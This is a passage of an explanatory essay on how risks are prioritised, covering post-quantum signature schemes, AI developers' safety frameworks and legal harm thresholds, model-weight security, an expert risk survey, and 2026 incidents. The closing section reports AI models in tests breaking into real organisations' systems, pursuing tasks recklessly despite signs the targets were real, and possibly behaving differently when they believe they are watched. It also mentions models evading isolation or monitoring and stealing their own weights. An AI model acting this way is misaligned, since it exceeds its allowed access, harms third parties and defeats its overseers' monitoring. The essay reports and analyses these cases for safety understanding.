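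A replaceable algorithm protects the archive against lock-in but does nothing for files that an intruder has already copied. The first version needs strong encryption to protect those files.

### When the replacement fails

The new defence may also turn out to be weak. HAWK was a post-quantum signature scheme that NIST was considering adding to its existing standards. It relied on the difficulty of recognising that two lattices, which are regular grids of points in a very large number of dimensions, have the same shape. In February 2026, John Mattsson named HAWK's immaturity and its reliance on this problem as disadvantages in *High‑level comments on additional signature schemes* (Mattsson, 2026). NIST still advanced HAWK to a third round in May, after two rounds of expert review over two years.

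*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) announced an attack on HAWK that the AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found in about 60 hours, working with one researcher. The model discovered a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) proves that an attacker can recover a key by solving a standard lattice problem in about half as many dimensions as before. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work fell from $2^{64}$ steps to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million.

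Larger versions of HAWK were still impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would have restored the intended security but removed much of the efficiency that made the scheme attractive. Its designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK on 29 July (The Hacker News, 2026). One of them, Léo Ducas, said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that they had gone "one step too far" in pursuing efficiency. Three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and a human researcher reached a similar result later the same week.

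Nobody had deployed HAWK, so nobody had to replace it. The attack does not affect the signature standards that NIST has already published, and organisations can continue moving to those. Waiting worked well here, because an organisation that had adopted HAWK early would have had to change its signatures twice. Early adoption would have been worse with encryption. SIKE, an earlier candidate for protecting secret keys, was broken by an attack that took about an hour on a laptop. Anyone who had relied on SIKE alone would have exposed every message that an eavesdropper had recorded.

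Signal reduced this danger by keeping its elliptic-curve cryptography alongside the new post-quantum algorithm. The older cryptography still protects messages if the new algorithm fails before large quantum computers exist. Once they exist, the older cryptography gives no protection against anyone who has one, and the secrecy of recorded conversations depends on the new algorithm alone.

The archive's designers could therefore consider using two post-quantum algorithms. If the first has a 10% chance of failing during the 30 years, it would reduce the expected loss from copying from 96 to about 10. Adding a second with an independent 10% chance of failing would reduce the loss to about 1, so the second is worth adding if it costs less than about 9. Independence is hard to achieve, since one discovery about lattices could break two lattice algorithms together. In March 2025 NIST chose HQC,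 which relies on error-correcting codes instead of lattices, as a backup for its main encryption standard.

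## How AI developers and lawmakers choose which harms to guard against first

Companies that build advanced AI release new models every few months, so each model is in use for a much shorter time than a dike or an encryption standard. Developers can reconsider the primary threat with each release. Since 2023 the largest developers have published safety frameworks, in which they explain which harms they guard against, how they test whether a model could cause them, and what protection they add if it could. The frameworks cover only a few kinds of harm, which developers choose mainly by severity.

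### How bad a harm has to be

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with "severe harm", which it defines as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A harm must also pass four other tests before OpenAI checks its major models for the ability to cause it:

- Somebody can describe a plausible path from the AI to the harm.
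- Tests can measure the abilities that the harm would require.
- Nobody could have caused the harm on that scale, or as cheaply, with the tools available in 2021.
- The harm is immediate, or nobody could feasibly put it right.

None of these tests sets a minimum probability. Three categories pass them all: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each, a model can reach a "High" or a "Critical" level. For biology, High means the model could help a novice make a known weapon, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. Critical means the model could help an expert create a dangerous new weapon, or could do all the laboratory work without people. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development.

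OpenAI considers more than severity when it chooses which harms to put on its list. A nuclear attack could be as bad as anything in the three categories, but OpenAI researches that risk without listing it, partly because much of the relevant knowledge is classified and outsiders can't test for it properly. This is understandable, but it directs attention to the harms that are easiest to measure. OpenAI also dropped political persuasion in 2025 because it did not fit the definition of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the clearer categories, while others were worried about the changes.

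In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. It was still using the Critical level in September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model was the first to reach that level for cyberattacks.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no figure for deaths or damage. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. The July 2026 edition was still the current one on 2 December, according to Anthropic (2026). It has four thresholds:

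- help with known chemical or biological weapons
- help with new ones that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19
- AI that people rely on heavily and that could sabotage their work
- AI that can automate research

Cyberattacks have no threshold of their own, although OpenAI treats them as one of its three main categories. Anthropic covers less severe harms in other policies, such as its rules for users.

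The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also refers to severe harm without giving a number. Several of its thresholds depend on whether a model would add "expected harm at severe scale", which accounts for likelihood as well as severity. The framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, automated research and harmful manipulation. The three companies sell similar products and all say they put the worst harms first, but their lists of harms differ, so the choice depends on more than severity.

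### Thresholds in law

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed the act with a higher casualty threshold, but amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul lowered the threshold to match California's. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing the July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI.

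| Law or code | Deaths or serious injuries | Financial damage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | 100 or more | $1 billion or more |
| RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| EU code | No number | No number |

SB 53 covers damage only if it comes from a single incident in which a model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The EU code lists four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks, including those to public health and fundamental rights, and decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable.

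These thresholds are far below OpenAI's own. A cyberattack that cost $50 billion would be 50 times California's threshold but would not count as severe harm under the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI therefore has a second document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion. OpenAI (2026) calls the older *Preparedness Framework* "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

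The second document also covers harmful manipulation, because the EU code requires it. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own list a year earlier, and therefore had to bring back much of a category that its severity test had excluded. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and has not set levels for it, though it has for the other three risks. It expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before release.

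California's SB 53 is limited to single incidents, so it leaves out harms that build up slowly. Suppose that one AI product contributes to 100 separate deaths a year, and another has a 1% chance each year of an accident that kills 5,000 people. The first has an expected toll of 100 deaths a year and the second 50, but only the second could cross the law's threshold. Other laws, such as those on product liability, may cover the first. A company that used SB 53 to rank harms in general would overlook the product with the larger expected toll.

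### Misuse and misalignment

Google DeepMind researchers explained their priorities in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025), which sorts severe harms by how they come about. In misuse, a person uses AI to do harm. In misalignment, the AI knowingly acts against its developer's intentions. A mistake is harm that the AI causes unknowingly, and a structural risk comes from many people, organisations and AI systems interacting, with none of them clearly at fault.

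"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security", a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, concentrates on misuse and misalignment. It argues that ordinary engineering, such as testing and gradual release, should already make severe mistakes much less likely, and that structural risks need changes in laws, institutions and social norms that no developer can make alone. This focus depends partly on what a developer could usefully build, which is sensible for a technical research plan but doesn't show that mistakes and structural risks are smaller harms.

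Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, has argued that misuse and misalignment should not be separated. There are good reasons for this view. Someone trying to seize power with AI would need systems that obeyed, and an AI system seeking power would probably need people to run its computers or carry out its plans. Investigators might never establish which had been directing the other. Some defences also work in both cases, such as monitoring, which can catch a dangerous action whether a person asked for it or the model decided on it alone. OpenAI lists forms of monitoring as safeguards against both malicious users and misaligned models.

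Other defences work against only misuse or only misalignment, or reduce one while making the other worse. Checking customers' identities does nothing about a misaligned model inside the company. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes misalignment less likely, but it also makes the model more useful to a corrupt manager giving the instructions. A team that used only one category could overlook that conflict, so it makes sense to analyse misuse and misalignment together but still test each defence against both.

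### Protecting model weights in stages

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards, and the company can't take the copy back. A theft can therefore cause delayed harm, as copying encrypted records does.

The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) divides possible thieves into five categories by how much effort they could put into one operation.

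| Category | Example | Rough effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hacker | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | State intelligence agency, ordinary operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Leading cyber power, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

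Each category of attacker has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, that would probably stop it. According to the report, SL5 was not yet achievable and would take years of work with help from national security agencies. A developer that required security against every attacker from the start therefore could not have kept a frontier model.

Anthropic built its defences in stages. In May 2025 it applied its ASL-3 security standard for the first time, to its model Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. The standard covered threats from criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary employees, but not from states that targeted Anthropic specifically or a small number of other groups with similar resources. On RAND's scale, the standard covered the first two categories and most of the third.

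One of its measures limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. If the weights took up a terabyte and the limit were one megabyte a second (both figures are invented), copying them would take more than 11 days, which would give security staff time to notice. The limit also slows down attackers whom the standard does not officially cover, just as a reactor's containment resists pressure from accidents its designers never analysed.

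Anthropic narrowed the standard eight days before applying it. The policy already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The change excluded all sophisticated insiders, including employees with access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen if somebody found a general way around the safeguards than if somebody stole the weights, and that few employees would be capable of theft. It added that the danger from automated research came mostly from AI sabotaging work inside the company, which requires no theft.

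This is a reasonable argument about which threat is larger. A state with its own weapons scientists also gains less than an amateur from a model that can explain known weapons. But Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that the exemption might cover much of the technical staff. The timing also left outsiders unable to tell whether the company had reassessed the attackers or adjusted the requirement to fit its defences, the same difficulty that arose with the changes to the design basis threat for nuclear plants.

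Delay is also risky because a model can turn out to be more dangerous than it seemed. OpenAI treats test results as a lower limit on what a model can do, since users keep finding better ways to get results from it. If someone had stolen a model's weights in 2025, later techniques might have made them more useful for harm. But a stolen model also becomes less valuable as newer ones appear, so the later harm from a theft depends on whether the old model can still do something dangerous that other available models cannot.

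The May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to promptly reduce the interim risk whenever it could not put the necessary safeguards in place immediately. Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten policy in February 2026 that separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Where the risk comes from new biological weapons or automated research, it recommends security roughly equal to RAND's SL4. For automated research, it adds protection against malicious insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations alone, because competitors with weaker protection might then set the pace.

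Anthropic's own plans include ambitious research projects on security and complete logging of its AI development. In November 2026 it said in an amended stock-market filing that it had reached the automated research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The recommended defence therefore now covers the attackers Anthropic had left for later, but there is no firm date for stopping them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, also lists model weight security among its measures for blocking misaligned models, which may now include stopping a model from stealing its own weights.

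### What 272 experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent attempt to rank AI harms, a survey carried out in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. Over three rounds, 272 experts considered 24 AI risks, and each estimated the severity only of those within their expertise.

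The experts spread their probabilities over a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or damage on a similar scale to something less tangible, such as democracy. These five risks had the highest average severity if nobody took further measures aimed at AI:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe in five years |
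|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10% line. The researchers did not ask for the overall chance of at least one catastrophe. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the overall chance would be about 85%, but several of them could lead to the same disaster.

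The definition of catastrophe helps to explain the high numbers. A loss of $100 billion is about a thousandth of annual world output, so a slow economic harm could count as a catastrophe without killing anyone. Treating that loss as equivalent to a million deaths implies a value of $100,000 per death, compared with $20 million per casualty in SB 53. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across kinds of harm. Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

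Averaging the levels also has the same problem as risk priority numbers. Competition ties with weapons and cyberattacks at 3.49, although the experts thought weapons and cyberattacks more likely to cause a catastrophe. If catastrophes account for most of the expected loss, the two should not tie. But the likelihood estimates are too uncertain to settle the order, because the study's 95% intervals overlap, at roughly 12% to 22% for competition and 15% to 28% for weapons and cyberattacks.

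The second set of answers, in which the experts assumed that governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions, might be more useful to a developer deciding what to build. Their estimates of the chance of catastrophe fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities, 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 7% for competition. The estimates for environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power also stayed above 10%, and no estimate fell below 5%. The experts expected precautions to cut the danger from competition by more than half. However, each expert may have imagined different precautions, and the risks that started highest had the most room to fall.

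The ranking also depended on the question. When all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, the risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use came eighth, although it ranked only 20th by severity. Some experts may have considered how common the problem is, which a severity score does not capture well.

### How well the frameworks rank risks

To rank risks by both severity and probability, a company has to say how much of each it will accept. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that companies rarely do. They scored the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

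Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving conditions that anyone could check. Most also scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks. A framework that combined the companies' best practice on every point would score 75% for governance but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. Companies can adopt committees and audits from older industries more easily than they can use those industries' failure rates.

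The scores measure written commitments, so a company could be safer, or less safe, than its document suggests. Anthropic has also replaced its policy since the scoring. Its August 2026 report goes beyond listing thresholds and gives a detailed argument about each threat, but its main claims still use phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". Two readers can agree with such a phrase while assuming probabilities that differ tenfold.

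Quantitative risk modelling replaces the words with a chain of estimates. Analysts describe one path to harm, break it into steps, and estimate each step with and without the AI model. With invented figures for two threats:

| | Attempts a year | Success without the model | Success with it | Deaths per success | Extra deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 10,000 | 200 |
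| Cyberattack on a hospital | 1,000 | 5% | 10% | 1 | 50 |

The biological attack ranks first, with four times as many extra deaths as the cyberattack. But if both of its estimated success rates were five times too high, its extra deaths would fall to 40 and the cyberattack would rank first, so the company knows to investigate those rates. The method's weakness is that the ranking depends on the success rate of an attack that has almost never happened. The hospital figures could come from records, but the biological ones would have to come from experts and laboratory studies. Even so, an explicit guess of 0.3% is easier to criticise and correct than the word "unlikely".

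### Catastrophes or everyday harms

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is among those who put catastrophic harms first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the probability of an AI disaster depends on how developers build and test their models, rather than being fixed. He wants laws that require risk assessments and outside testing and allow governments to block risky training. The case for acting early is strongest for irreversible harms. Aviation became safer partly because people learned from crashes, but Stelling and colleagues point out that an AI-enabled biological weapon or a loss of control over AI might leave little chance to learn.

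In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they argue that people and organisations will determine how fast its effects arrive. They call for institutional reform and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence. For example, a hospital that can work from paper records for a week can cope with an AI-driven cyberattack, a criminal with older tools or a faulty software update.

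Others start from harms that are already happening. Saeri and colleagues note that privacy violations, discriminatory decisions and deepfake fraud hurt people every day. Organisations can count these harms, test a remedy and see within months whether it worked, which they can't do for a catastrophe that has never occurred. A framework that covers only harms that kill thousands of people gives a developer no reason to count or remedy these everyday harms, although the developer's other policies may.

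Asking who should act resolves part of the disagreement. Only a developer can secure its model's weights or train the model to refuse dangerous requests, whereas hospitals, banks and governments have to build most of the resilience. The developer's framework can reasonably prioritize catastrophic misuse while public money goes to recovery from many kinds of failure. Resilience is a poor substitute for prevention when a harm, such as an engineered pandemic, spreads faster than people can recover.

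Two defences still conflict when one weakens the other. If a company restricts its best cybersecurity model to a few trusted customers, criminals find it harder to use, but so do the small hospitals and software projects that need to find their own security flaws. The right choice depends on how soon criminals will get a similar model elsewhere. If that takes six months, the restriction helps most when defenders use the time to fix those flaws.

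### When models entered real systems during tests

In 2026 several models broke into real organisations' computer systems during tests. OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September, CNN reported one involving Meta, and The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. None of these incidents caused harm anywhere near the thresholds in the frameworks or in SB 53, and moderate, repeated failures like these rank near the bottom when harms are ordered by severity.

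Some of the incidents had ordinary causes. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's models had been told that they were in a simulation, but somebody had misconfigured the tests and left them connected to the internet. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not running its monitoring system on the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

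These failures can also lead to the severe threats. OpenAI had warned in its 2025 framework that a model able to get past isolation or monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. A break-out from a test can therefore be an early step towards a catastrophe, as a small pipe break was at a reactor. Suppose that developers have ten break-outs a year and that one in 1,000 would end in disaster. The expected rate is then one disaster every 100 years, and halving the number of break-outs would halve it. Developers can count the break-outs, although the one in 1,000 is a guess.

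OpenAI responded by making new monitoring compulsory for the training of its most capable models and pausing some training for about two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* named the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra as the two developments behind its concern. The monitoring requires roughly 20% extra computing and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. That is useful if staff can still stop or reverse the damage by then, but some cyberattacks do their damage sooner, so isolating the test properly remains the better first defence.

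The incidents also fit badly into DeepMind's categories. Anthropic judged that its models had been misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they did. A human mistake had given them the network connection. Either retraining the models to correct the misalignment or checking the network settings to catch the mistake might have prevented the break-ins, but a company that addressed only one of these causes would have no second safeguard if its measure failed.

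These incidents don't show how often models fail in everyday use, because testers had asked the models to attack computer systems, sometimes with safeguards switched off, which few customers can do. But confusion about what was real doesn't fully explain the models' behavior. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, had a separate incident in July in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked just as often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so this result may partly reflect how they behave when they think they are being watched.
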